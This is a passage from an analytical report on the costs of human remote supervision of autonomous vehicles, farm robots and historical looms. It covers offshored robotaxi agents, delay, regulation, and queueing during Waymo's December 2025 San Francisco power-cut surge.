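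According to the company's payroll records, weavers could not keep up when the mill moved them from two looms to three in 1842, so it slowed the looms by about 15%. Output per loom took more than a year to recover, and the lost output came to about 15% of a year's production per loom. New weavers on three or four looms also took longer to reach full speed than earlier recruits had taken on two. Bessen thinks they had to learn to anticipate stoppages, catch faults before they did much damage and coordinate their work across the looms.

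Historians such as Caroline Ware and Hannah Josephson argued instead that the owners simply made the weavers work harder. Bessen replies that effort should have been greatest in the summer of 1842, when weavers had three looms and their pay per yard had not yet been cut. But output per weaver did not clearly rise until early 1844, after two pay cuts. The timing fits learning better than effort, though Bessen accepts that weavers may also have worked harder. The monthly records come from only one weaving room.

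Over the whole century from 1800 to 1900, inventions contributed more to technical progress in weaving than workers' learning did, though Bessen estimates that learning accounted for a third to a half of it. Bessen concluded in the published version of the study, *More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (2012), that better workers spent less time monitoring the looms.

Remote agents can also improve with practice. Motional evaluates its agents partly on how quickly they connect and resolve a request, and Waymo measures correctness and handling time. Faster answers let each agent support more cars, even if the cars need help as often as before.

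But a company loses its supervisors' skills when they leave, while a software update reaches every machine and stays there. Lowell's weavers took six months or more to learn the job. An agent who learned at that pace and stayed for two years would spend at least a quarter of their time there learning. Bessen found that giving weavers a third loom became worthwhile in 1842 partly because they had begun to stay longer, and partly because cloth had become cheaper relative to wages, so the output lost during training cost less. By the same reasoning, a company whose supervisors leave quickly, or whose machines are expensive to keep waiting, should increase the number of machines per supervisor more slowly.

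Bessen could separate the weavers' progress from improvements in the looms because the looms hardly changed for 20 years. A robotaxi company updates its software while its agents gain experience, so it can tell whether the software or the experience raised its ratio of vehicles to agents only if it measures the request rate and the handling time separately.

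## Pay, location and legal limits on supervision

Better software and more experienced agents reduce the hours of supervision a fleet needs. A company can also pay less for each hour by giving simple requests to lower-paid staff or moving the work to a country with lower wages. Waymo probably does both. US legislators object to moving the work overseas, and some of their proposals would also limit how many vehicles one person may supervise.

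### Tiers and the average wage

Requests that Waymo's cars do not resolve themselves go to agents in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Waymo told Markey that it oversees the Philippine agents, about half of the total, through vendor companies. Collisions and other incidents go to the Event Response Team, made up of Waymo's most senior agents, who all work in the United States.

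Separate teams lose some of the benefit of pooling. Suppose a fleet's simple requests keep 25 people busy on average and its incidents keep four busy. If everyone can handle everything, the square-root rule with β = 1 gives 35 people on duty. All of them need collision training, and at $45 an hour each they cost $1,575 an hour. Separate teams need 30 people for simple requests and six for incidents, one more in total. But the company can pay the request team less, and if incident staff still cost $45 an hour, the split saves money when request staff cost under $43.50. At $30 the total bill is $1,170 an hour. At $7.50 it is $495, and the incident team accounts for more than half of it while doing about a seventh of the work.

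The effect of a half-offshore pool on the average wage is:

average wage = US wage × (1 − share of hours abroad × (1 − wage abroad / US wage))

The table assumes that the loaded wage in the United States is $30, that half of all hours are worked abroad, and that each agent-hour covers 340 miles and 34 trips, as at Waymo in February 2026. The wages abroad are illustrative.

| Loaded wage abroad | Average wage | Supervision per mile | Supervision per trip | Saved per year |
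|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 (no saving) | $30.00 | 8.8 cents | $0.88 | – |
| $15 | $22.50 | 6.6 cents | $0.66 | $4.6 million |
| $7.50 | $18.75 | 5.5 cents | $0.55 | $6.9 million |
| $3 | $16.50 | 4.9 cents | $0.49 | $8.3 million |

The unknown Philippine wage has a limited effect on the saving. Even if the agents abroad worked for nothing, the average wage would fall only by half. At $7.50, Waymo would save 3.3 cents a mile, less than 3% of the $1.29 a mile that BCG thinks a robotaxi could eventually cost to run. A wage of $3 would save another 0.7 cents a mile. The saving shrinks if agents abroad take longer over each request, but at a quarter of the US wage they could take almost four times as long and still cost less.

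Time zones may be another reason to base staff in the Philippines. Manila is 15 hours ahead of Phoenix, so Phoenix's 6 p.m. evening peak falls at 9 a.m. in Manila. An Arizona night shift from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. runs from noon to 9 p.m. in Manila. A company with centres in both places can cover the whole day with few people working at night. Waymo did not say whether it divides the hours this way.

### Low pay instead of a high ratio

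Since supervision costs w/N per machine-hour, a low wage can make up for a low ratio. A supervisor who earns $7.50 an hour and covers ten machines costs 75 cents per machine-hour, the same as one who earns $30 and covers 40. The wage matters most when the ratio is low. Cutting it from $30 to $7.50 saves $22.50 per machine-hour if each supervisor covers one machine, but 56 cents if each covers 40.

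Some services sold as automatic seem to have relied on low wages in this way. Sims reports in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that remote workers in the Philippines oversaw most of the orders that Presto Automation's drive-through system took for fast-food restaurants. Sims also reports that workers in India monitored customers in shops that used Amazon's Just Walk Out system, which was supposed to charge people for what they took without a checkout. Both are software systems, not robots, but the same cost limit applies. If a person has to look at most transactions, the service can be much cheaper than a cashier only if that person's wages are low.

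Cheaper supervisors also weaken the case for better software. In the earlier example, where each answer cost $1, a fix had to prevent 50,000 requests to pay for itself within a year. At 25 cents an answer, it has to prevent 200,000. A company that moves its supervision abroad should therefore leave more problems to people, and its ratio may rise more slowly than a competitor's with higher-paid staff.

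### Delay

On 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote agents worked in the Philippines. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026), Senator Markey objected that information could arrive late, that the agents might not know US roads and that the arrangement was open to cyberattack. He also criticised companies for automating driving jobs while relying on lower-paid workers abroad. A Waymo spokesman said the Philippine staff were part of an effort to expand the company's operations globally.

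On delay, Waymo argued that physical distance matters much less than the route data takes through the network. Its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey replied that Waymo's own figures contradict this, because its overseas delay is two-thirds longer. It collected these figures for the one-way delay between car and agent:

| Company and location of agents | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
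|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, Michigan | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, United States | 150 ms | not given |
| Nuro, United States | 200 ms | not given |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | not given |
| Motional, Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | not given |
| Zoox, United States | not given | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

Both sides are partly right about distance. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second, so it takes about 8 ms to cover 1,000 miles and at least 60 ms to cover the roughly 12,000 km between Arizona and the Philippines. Distance therefore adds negligible delay within the United States but probably explains more than half of the extra 100 ms from Manila. But Motional's agents in Nevada see their cars' surroundings later than Waymo's agents in the Philippines do. Requiring agents to be in the country therefore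 does not guarantee a short delay, as a direct limit on the delay would.

A delay of 100 ms matters more when someone is steering a car remotely than when they are advising it. A car travels about 1.1 metres in that time at 25 mph, and about 2.9 metres at 65 mph. A remote driver would be reacting to a view of the road that is 100 ms old, and their command would then take more time to reach the car. Markey's staff cite research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but they found no research or federal standard for remote assistance. Waymo's agents need seconds to look at a scene and answer, so wherever they sit, the car acts on advice based on a view that is seconds old. Another 200 ms for the round trip adds 4% to a five-second answer.

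Waymo's main reply is that the vehicle keeps control. This answers the delay objection well, because the car can detect anything that appears after the agent has looked. It is less convincing when the agent's advice is wrong for a reason that the sensors do not detect or the software does not weigh properly, as the school-bus case showed.

### Licences and security

Waymo requires its Philippine agents to hold a local driving licence, keep a clean driving record, pass drug tests and speak English at an upper-intermediate level. It trains them in the road rules where its cars drive and retrains them every six months. Markey's staff consider this inadequate, because road rules differ between countries and a US licence is the most basic proof that someone knows American road rules.

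A licence is a crude test for this job. An agent doesn't need one to check whether a car is empty. An agent deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus must know US rules, but a test on that question would be better evidence than a driving exam taken years before. A strict licence rule would also exclude some capable people, such as the few Motional agents who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability. They are the only exception to the US-licence rule that Markey's staff found outside Waymo.

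The best evidence would come from comparing the error rates of Waymo's US and Philippine agents on the same types of request. Waymo tracks correctness but gave Markey no figures. Markey's staff did not know whether the agent in the school-bus case held a US licence.

The security objection is that someone could break into the connection, or that a foreign government could use its laws to make demands of people and companies. Waymo's safeguards address the risk of a break-in. Agents use company devices with hardware security keys, all communication is encrypted, and each account can reach only the tools its owner is certified to use. In 2025 the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited the remote assistance programme, including its cybersecurity, and spent several days at one of the centres. These measures do not change what a court or security agency in the Philippines could require of a vendor's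 staff. Waymo also presents its spread of centres as protection, because work moves to another site if one fails. A company can get most of that protection from several sites in one country, as Zoox does.

### Rules on where supervisors work

After publishing his findings, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. Congress took up trucks first, in the BUILD America 250 Act. This surface-transportation bill contains the first national framework for driverless trucks and would require "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to be in the United States or its territories, as Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash*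 (2026) reported in May.

This clause would change little at first. Aurora already employs all its specialists in Texas and Pennsylvania, and FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators* reported that another driverless-truck developer had committed to keeping its operators in the U.S. The clause covers trucks, so it would not affect Waymo's robotaxis. It would cost truck companies the saving from supervision at $7.50 an hour instead of $30. For a truck at 60 mph, that saving is 3.8 cents a mile with ten trucks per supervisor and just under a cent with 40.

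The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described two further provisions in June. Remote staff who perform parts of the driving task, or stand ready to take over, would need the qualifications to drive a commercial truck. Time they spend monitoring a driverless truck would count as driving time under the limits on truckers' hours. Truckers may drive for at most 11 hours in a shift, so Aurora's 12-hour shifts would comply if they included an hour of breaks. It is unclear whom these provisions cover. Aurora says its specialists only advise and never drive. If so, the driver rules may not apply to them, though the location rule still may.

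California regulates both autonomous cars and autonomous trucks. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April. According to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, the rules set licensing and training standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, and let the department limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area when safety requires it.

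The rules also set a deadline that works like a staffing minimum. Zhou (2026) reported in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* that companies must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds. Suppose a company gets one such call an hour on average, lasting ten minutes. Under the Erlang C model, 16% of calls would miss the deadline with one person on duty for them, 1.2% with two people and less than 0.1% with three. Three people would be busy with calls less than 6% of the time, so the company would want them to do other work that they can drop at once. A small company cannot spread this staffing cost over thousands of cars as a large one can.

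A California bill, SB 1246, would go further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes a version that would require remote assistants, remote drivers and local technicians to be in the United States and hold a California licence, and passenger services to meet a set ratio of remote assistants. The California Assembly Transportation Committee describes the same location and licence rules. In the digest published by CalMatters, however, the location rule applies to remote drivers, and manufacturers must keep enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. Waymo has no remote drivers, so the digest's wording would let its agents stay where they are. The committees' broader wording would bar its Philippine centres from California work and require its agents in Arizona and Michigan to hold California licences.

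### The price of a cap of three

China's national guidance of 2023 reportedly requires one remote operator for every three fully driverless vehicles. WeRide reports 40 cars per person in China, and Elektroniktidningen reported 20 for Pony.ai. Both figures exceed the limit of three, so local authorities may allow higher ratios than the guidance, or the companies may count people or vehicles differently. In either case, a ratio in a national document is poor evidence of how companies staff their services.

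By the cost formula, under a binding cap of three cars per person, supervision at $30 an hour costs $10 per car-hour, or 67 cents a mile at 15 mph. That is two-thirds less than the $2.00 a mile for one driver per car at the same wage, but far more than Waymo's current staffing costs. The table applies a cap of three to Waymo's February 2026 operation. "Half abroad" assumes $7.50 an hour for agents outside the United States.

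| Staffing | People on duty | Cost per mile, all in the US | Cost per mile, half abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 70 | 8.8 cents | 5.5 cents |
| Three cars in service per person | about 530 | 67 cents | 42 cents |
| Three cars in the fleet per person | 1,000 | $1.26 | 79 cents |

Changing only the definition of a vehicle nearly doubles the cost. If the cap counted every car in the fleet, US-based supervision would cost about as much per mile as BCG expects the entire service to cost. The second row assumes the company can match its staff to the roughly 1,600 cars on the road in an average hour.

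A cap also makes a location rule much more expensive. Bringing all the work back to the United States would cost 3.3 cents a mile with Waymo's current staffing, but 25 cents under a cap of three cars in service per worker. A cap without a location rule would give companies a stronger reason to move the work abroad.

Most of the money would pay for idle time. If Waymo's agents are now busy half the time, they would be busy about four minutes an hour under a cap of three cars in service per agent. Reducing requests for help would no longer save the company labour, so it would lose one of its main reasons to improve the software. Riders and other road users would still benefit from fewer stopped cars.

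A limit on waiting time would be cheaper than a cap on machines per person if the aim is quick answers. In the earlier example of 3,000 machines that each need two minutes of help an hour, 130 people can answer 99.75% of requests immediately, while a cap of three machines per person would require 1,000 people. A cap therefore needs another justification, such as emergencies that hit many cars at once or the need to watch the cars continuously.

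France regulates the minimum crew instead, which is two remote operators in the ministry's cost model. At €33 an hour each, they cost €6.60 per car-hour in a fleet of ten, 66 cents in a fleet of 100 and practically nothing in a fleet of 1,000. A minimum crew therefore costs small companies much more per vehicle than large ones, while a cap costs every company the same per vehicle.

### Crop robots and supervision on site

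Agriculture has some of the strictest supervision rules, because some jurisdictions require a person in the field. *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops* (Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed these rules. California required an operator at the controls of any self-propelled farm machine. It allowed remote operation only if the operator watched the machine and nearby workers at all times, could easily reach the controls, and kept the machine to 2 mph. The rule dates from a time when people worked beside slow harvesting machines. In the European Union, the machinery directive required a "driver in control", which many member states took to mean a supervisor on site. A replacement proposed in 2021 allowed remote control but did not provide for fully driverless machines.

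Lowenberg-DeBoer and his co-authors estimated the cost of such rules with a model that finds the most profitable plan for a grain farm in the English West Midlands. Its data come from a Harper Adams University project that grew wheat and barley with autonomous machines. The researchers compared supervision for 10%, 50% and 100% of the robots' time in the field. In each case, one person could supervise every robot on the farm at once.

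With full supervision, robots produced wheat at a higher cost than ordinary tractors on the smallest farm, at 66 hectares, but for about £11 a tonne less on the largest, at 500 hectares. Nearly all the benefit of the robots disappeared for small and medium farms. The researchers then assumed that lighter machines compact the soil less and raise yields by 10%, which field trials had not tested. Under this assumption, wheat produced with full supervision cost £152 a tonne on the smallest farm and £109 on the largest.

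The gap between farms arises because the law requires one person in the field regardless of how many robots work there, so a larger farm divides that person's wage among more machines and more grain. A cap on robots per person would instead require a large farm to hire more people as it added robots. Fencing the robots in would cost small farms even more. The researchers estimated that deer fencing for the 66-hectare farm would cost about £136,000 and more than triple its total investment.

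Constant supervision costs more per hectare when the robot is slow. Ørum, Tamirat and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal use of agricultural robot in arable crop rotation*, studied a 200-hectare Dutch farm that uses both a tractor and a robot, and found that remote supervision time was important to the robot's value. They assumed that one person can supervise only one robot and costs €35 an hour. When sowing row crops, the tractor pulls a six-metre implement at 5 km/h and the robot a three-metre one at 4.5 km/h. Without turns and stops, the tractor would sow 3 hectares an hour and the robot 1.35. The table shows the resulting labour cost.

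| Machine and supervision | Labour per hectare |
|---|---|
| Tractor with a driver | €11.70 |
| Robot, 5 minutes of supervision an hour | €2.20 |
| Robot, 15 minutes an hour | €6.50 |
| Robot, 30 minutes an hour | €13.00 |
| Robot, constant supervision | €25.90 |

If a person must supervise the robot for more than 27 minutes of each hour it works, the robot needs more labour per hectare than the tractor. Constant supervision adds €14 of labour per hectare, while the robot saves only about €4 of fuel. One person watching robots all the time would need to cover at least 2.2 of them to match a tractor driver, or 3.1 at California's 2 mph limit.

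Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2023), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, asked how much supervision a farmer would choose if no law required it. They built on the same farm model and compared four scenarios that differed in how much human intervention the robots needed. The most profitable level of supervision ranged from 13% to 85% of the robots' field time, depending on the number of interventions, the supervisor's location and the number of robots.

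Supervising a robot on site can save a farmer time even when nobody requires it. Suppose a robot stops from time to time, each fix takes five minutes, and the farmhouse is ten minutes away. If the farmer waits at the farmhouse, each stop takes 25 minutes, including the trip there and back. If the farmer stays in the field, each hour of robot work takes 60 minutes of the farmer's time, plus five minutes for each stop. The two options take the same time at three stops per hour of robot work, and staying takes less time when there are more.

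With three robots in the field, the threshold for staying there falls to one stop per robot-hour, because the robots share the farmer's time. If the farmhouse is only two and a half minutes away, a single robot would have to stop 12 times an hour before staying was worthwhile. If an idle hour of the robot costs as much as an hour of the farmer's time, the threshold for one robot falls from three stops an hour to two, because staying also saves the robot from waiting for the farmer to arrive.

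A law that requires full supervision therefore costs little on farms whose robots break down often, since those farmers would be in the field most of the time anyway, and costs the most where robots are reliable. Maritan and colleagues conclude that manufacturers and researchers should prioritize reliability, but a farmer who must stay in the field by law gains less from a reliable robot.

Other industries have had looser rules. Driverless trucks have worked in open-pit mines since 2008, and Western Australia's code of practice for them does not require on-site supervision, so one person often supervises several trucks remotely. Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues observed that drone crop spraying spread fastest in countries with flexible supervision rules, such as China and Brazil, and very slowly in the United Kingdom, where the pilot had to keep the drone in sight. The United Kingdom also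 restricted spraying from the air, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from supervision rules.

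## When many machines need help at once

Staffing formulas such as Erlang C assume that machines call for help independently of one another. But a power cut, a flood or a traffic jam can make hundreds of cars call within minutes, and then even a generously staffed centre falls far behind. The best-documented surge of this kind occurred in Waymo's San Francisco service during a power cut in December 2025.

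### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for an answer. Waymo explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted three days later, that it had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

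Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars handled the failures for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began to call some cars back because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off. Waymo does not explain in the filing why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set at about 5 p.m., and darkness may have made the cars request confirmation more often.

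Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500, so nearly a third of it faced the same problem that day. The 829 cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars stopped more than once, so some reports were wrong to describe 1,500 stalled cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it after the other 60 or so. The count of stops includes ordinary traffic delays, so it is only a rough measure of how often cars waited for an agent.

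Waymo has not disclosed how long its cars blocked streets. Its representatives declined to say at a city hearing on 2 March 2026, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The agency reported that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and that others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana. At 5:46 p.m. he wrote that a car was blocking a fire engine. At 8:24 p.m. she replied that her teams had cleared all the locations before 7 p.m.

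City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its emergency services hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported. If each call took ten minutes, all 31 would have required only about five hours of work, so a few people reserved for the hotline could probably have answered them. Waymo blamed the surge in remote assistance requests for the slow hotline too, which suggests that the hotline and remote assistance shared staff.

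### What changed afterwards

Waymo changed its software to alert staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and to let them mark a region as blacked out so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The company also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for handling the most urgent problems first. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), it said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but its representatives could not say how many people it had added. Another Waymo manager said the company can increase remote assistance with demand, but in December any extra agents came too late to prevent the queue.

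Regulators changed less. When the Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo, the company at first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then disclosed it three weeks later. Waymo argued that the event raised no safety issue that the commission needed to address in its current rule-making. The Department of Motor Vehicles was already drafting the rules it announced in April. AB 1777, a 2024 state law, created the requirement to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and set a deadline of 1 July 2026. Waymo was far from meeting that requirement during the power cut.

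Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the drone study discussed earlier and has advised the US road-safety regulator, wanted federal rules to guarantee backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. He called the outage an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

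Two later events support Koopman's wish for a broader test. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on streets flooded by a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Software that recognizes blackouts would not have prevented either event. A larger remote team would have done little for the cars in July, because remote agents cannot recharge a battery.

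### How a queue outgrows its agents

Suppose ordinary requests, each lasting a minute, keep 49 of Waymo's 70 agents busy on average. If the requests arrive independently, the number of busy agents typically varies by about seven, the square root of 49, so the 21 free agents are a generous reserve. By the Erlang C formula, only about 0.3% of requests would have to wait.

If 1,000 cars ask for help at the same moment and each needs one minute, the 21 free agents take about 48 minutes to clear the queue, and the average car waits 23 minutes. If all 70 agents helped these cars first, they would finish in 14 minutes, but about 700 requests from other cars would have piled up by then. Clearing both groups would still take about 48 minutes in total.

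The 48-minute figure is based on each car requesting help only once. In a blackout, a car that has crossed one dark junction soon reaches another. The next table shows what happens if 800 cars keep driving and request help again at regular intervals, with 21 agents available.

| Driving time between requests | Agents busy if no car had to wait | Cars moving with 21 agents | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
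| 5 minutes | 133 | 105 | 695 |
| 10 minutes | 73 | 210 | 590 |
| 20 minutes | 38 | 420 | 380 |
| 100 minutes | 8 | 792 | 8 |

In the first three rows, the queue never clears. It stops growing only because a stopped car can't generate new requests, as in the factories where one worker tended several machines. The change between the last two rows is abrupt. Once cars need help less often than about every 37 minutes, the 21 agents can keep up and nearly all the cars move.

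A brief burst has little effect on average workload. A thousand one-minute requests once a year add less than 17 hours of work, so a company that plans its staffing from annual averages would hardly notice them. It has to start from the size of the burst and the time it will allow:

free agents needed = requests in the burst × handling time / time allowed

The number of operators needed to handle a burst of simultaneous requests is proportional to the size of the burst. Under the square-root rule, a large fleet has proportionally fewer spare operators than a small one, but doubling a fleet within one city also doubles the number of cars affected by the next power cut there.

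### Batch arrivals

Daw and colleagues found the same proportionality for a different kind of burst. They studied look-ahead assistance, in which a car approaching an uncertain situation sends its data to a remote centre. Software simulates many ways the scene could develop and gives each one to a different person, who chooses or draws a path, so the car has a response ready for whichever one occurs. One car's request therefore creates a batch of tasks. Larger batches make the car safer because they cover less likely futures or let several people check the same one.

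"How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches" shows that when the size of the batches and the number of agents grow together, the queue behaves like water in a reservoir. Each batch raises the level suddenly, and the work then drains away until the next one arrives. While there are more tasks than agents, every agent is busy and the level falls at a constant rate. Once there are fewer tasks than agents, some agents are free and the level falls more slowly. The chance of overload depends on the number of agents relative to the size of a batch, so a centre whose batches double in size needs about twice as many agents to keep that chance the same.

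The number of agents needed also depends on the service standard, and the researchers consider two. A centre can aim to have at least one agent free when a batch of tasks arrives, so that some of the work starts at once, or enough agents free to start the whole batch. The stricter standard always requires at least as many agents as there are tasks in a batch. For 1,000 stranded cars, it would mean more than 1,000 agents, which no company would pay for.

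A simple extension of the square-root rule shows how much batches cost. If requests always come in batches of b, and handling times are exponentially distributed, then:

staff = R + β√(R × (b + 1) / 2)

With b = 1 this is the ordinary rule. Batches of only seven double the slack, so a centre needs more operators on its roster if road closures regularly stop a handful of cars at once. The table uses β = 1 and an average of two batches arriving in the time it takes to handle one request.

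| Requests per batch | Workload | Staff if requests were independent | Staff if they come in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 214 | 300 |
| 250 | 500 | 522 | 750 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,032 | 1,500 |

As the centre grows, staff per unit of workload falls from 1.07 to 1.03 if requests arrive independently, but stays at 1.5 if they arrive in batches. The rule is less accurate when batches are rare, and Daw and colleagues warn against this kind of approximation when few requests arrive.

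They estimated staffing from taxi data for New York and Los Angeles and from the disengagements that Waymo and Cruise reported for 2018. They concluded that a remote centre needs far fewer people than one safety driver per car, even with several people answering each request. Those estimates have the same weakness as Goodall's request rate. The model covers one car sending many tasks at once, not many cars each sending one, but the arithmetic of a batch is the same, and they list disasters among the model's other uses.

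### The price of a standing reserve

Clearing 1,000 one-minute requests in five minutes takes 200 available agents. At a loaded wage of $25 an hour, keeping them available around the clock costs about $44 million a year, or $14,600 per vehicle in a fleet of 3,000. At Waymo's mileage in February 2026, that is 21 cents a mile, about three times what all 70 of its agents would cost at the same wage.

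The 21 agents who are free anyway account for $4.6 million of this, so the extra 179 cost about $39 million. If one such burst happens each year, the extra agents cut the average wait from 23 minutes to two and save about 355 hours of waiting, at about $110,000 per hour. No fleet operator would pay that for the use of its cars, so the case for a reserve has to rest on the delays to ambulances, buses and drivers stuck behind the stopped cars.

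Reserve agents could do other work between emergencies, such as reviewing recorded sessions for training data, which would recover part of their wages. Spreading the fleet over more cities would save more. A fleet of 30,000 with 10,000 cars in each of three cities needs 2,000 free agents to clear one city's burst in five minutes, and the price per vehicle is still $14,600. The same fleet with 1,000 cars in each of 30 cities needs only 200 agents, or $1,460 per vehicle. One reserve can serve all 30 cities as long as they do not have emergencies on the same day, but a faulty software update could stop every car in every city at once.

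### Cheaper measures

The table compares ways to handle the same 1,000 requests, assuming that people on call earn $3 an hour for being available and that the average fare is $20.

| Measure | Time to clear the queue | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 minutes | – |
| 179 more agents always on duty | 5 minutes | $39 million a year |
| 179 agents on call, at work within 15 minutes | 18 minutes | $4.7 million a year |
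| Half the cars withdrawn beforehand | 24 minutes | about $48,000 in fares per six-hour emergency |
| Cars ask a tenth as often | 5 minutes | engineering |

The cheapest solution is for cars to ask for help less often. A company can justify this with the rule that a car should ask only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of asking. Suppose an error at a junction would cost $10,000 on average. If asking normally costs $1, the car should ask whenever its chance of error is above 0.01%. If the car would block the junction for 23 minutes while waiting, at a cost to other people of $10 a minute, asking costs about $230 and the threshold rises to 2.3%. Waymo's cars were as cautious as usual even as the cost of asking rose. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended their performance and said they could have avoided the jams if they had been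 allowed to proceed without the check.

This solution depends on engineers foreseeing the emergency. A car with a blackout setting can handle a dark traffic signal, but an earthquake may also break the road beyond the signal, which the setting may not account for.

Withdrawing cars works for almost any cause. Waymo's 3,000 cars made 400,000 trips a week, or about 0.8 trips per car per hour, so pausing 1,000 cars for six hours loses roughly $95,000 in fares. A company could do that about 400 times a year for the price of the extra reserve, so it should pause early and often. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that Waymo tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the November flood, and paused the service at around 11 a.m. It names two cars that still got stuck.

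In December 2025, Waymo kept operating through the five hours between the first dark traffic signals and the surge in requests for help. PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic, and Waymo did not want to cancel trips under way because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. A pause also strands people who were counting on a ride, some of whom may be in an emergency. Cars that drive back to a depot meet more dark junctions and make more requests, so it can be better to park them where they are. Waymo sent some cars back and parked others.

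On-call staff would cut the queue to 18 minutes for about an eighth of the price of a standing reserve, but the 179 people called in would need to be trained already. If Waymo employs roughly 280 to 315 agents to keep 70 on duty, about 210 to 245 are off duty at any time, many of them asleep. Its agents in the Philippines would have been the easiest to call in that evening, since 5 p.m. in San Francisco was 9 a.m. in Manila. Waymo also told the commission that more than 100 specialists are available around the clock for major incidents, but did not say whether they can answer requests from cars.

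Answering the most urgent cars first adds almost no cost. If 50 of the 1,000 cars are blocking a junction or an emergency route, 21 agents who take those first can answer them all in about three minutes, although the whole queue still takes 48. It is hard to know which 50 are urgent, because that information often comes from the dispatchers who could not get through.

None of these measures moves a car that cannot drive. At the French ministry's figure of 30 minutes per field visit, the 60 or so retrievals in December would take one crew about 30 hours, or ten crews about three hours, if the crews could get through the traffic. At the March hearing, supervisors heard a suggestion that Waymo could use companies like DoorDash, the delivery service, to find extra workers to help with stalled cars.

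### Losing the network or a centre

A failure of the mobile network is harder to plan for because it cuts the cars off from every agent, however many are free. Accounts differ on whether this happened in San Francisco. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* says the cars lost contact when 5G service died, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected the same. Waymo's filing gives the volume of requests as the only cause. Those requests must have reached the company over some network, which supports its account. But mobile masts often run on batteries for a few hours after a power cut, so service could have failed in some streets by the evening.

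When the network is down, the outcome depends on what the car does without an answer. Aurora's trucks have to stay safe without a network, and the company's internal policies include plans for network disruptions. Waymo's cars waited for an answer, some of them at junctions. A car that parks itself after a minute without a reply would cause less trouble, whether the agents are busy or unreachable.

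When a remote centre is lost, the network still works but part of the staff is gone. A company with k equally staffed centres that share all requests needs k/(k − 1) times its normal staff to meet its usual standard after losing one. The table shows the result for the workload of 49, for which the square-root rule with β = 1 gives 56 people. Wages are again $25 an hour.

| Centres | Agents on duty | Extra cost per year |
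|---|---|---|
| 2 | 112 | $12.3 million |
| 3 | 84 | $6.1 million |
| 4 | 75 | $4.2 million |
| 8 | 64 | $1.8 million |

With 70 agents spread evenly over its four centres, Waymo would have about 52 left after losing one centre. They could still handle a workload of 49, but they would be busy about 93% of the time and could not absorb even a small burst of requests. The agents may not be spread evenly at every hour, though. If the Philippine centres cover most of the American night, a broken link to Manila at 2 a.m. in Phoenix would cut off far more than a quarter of the staff.

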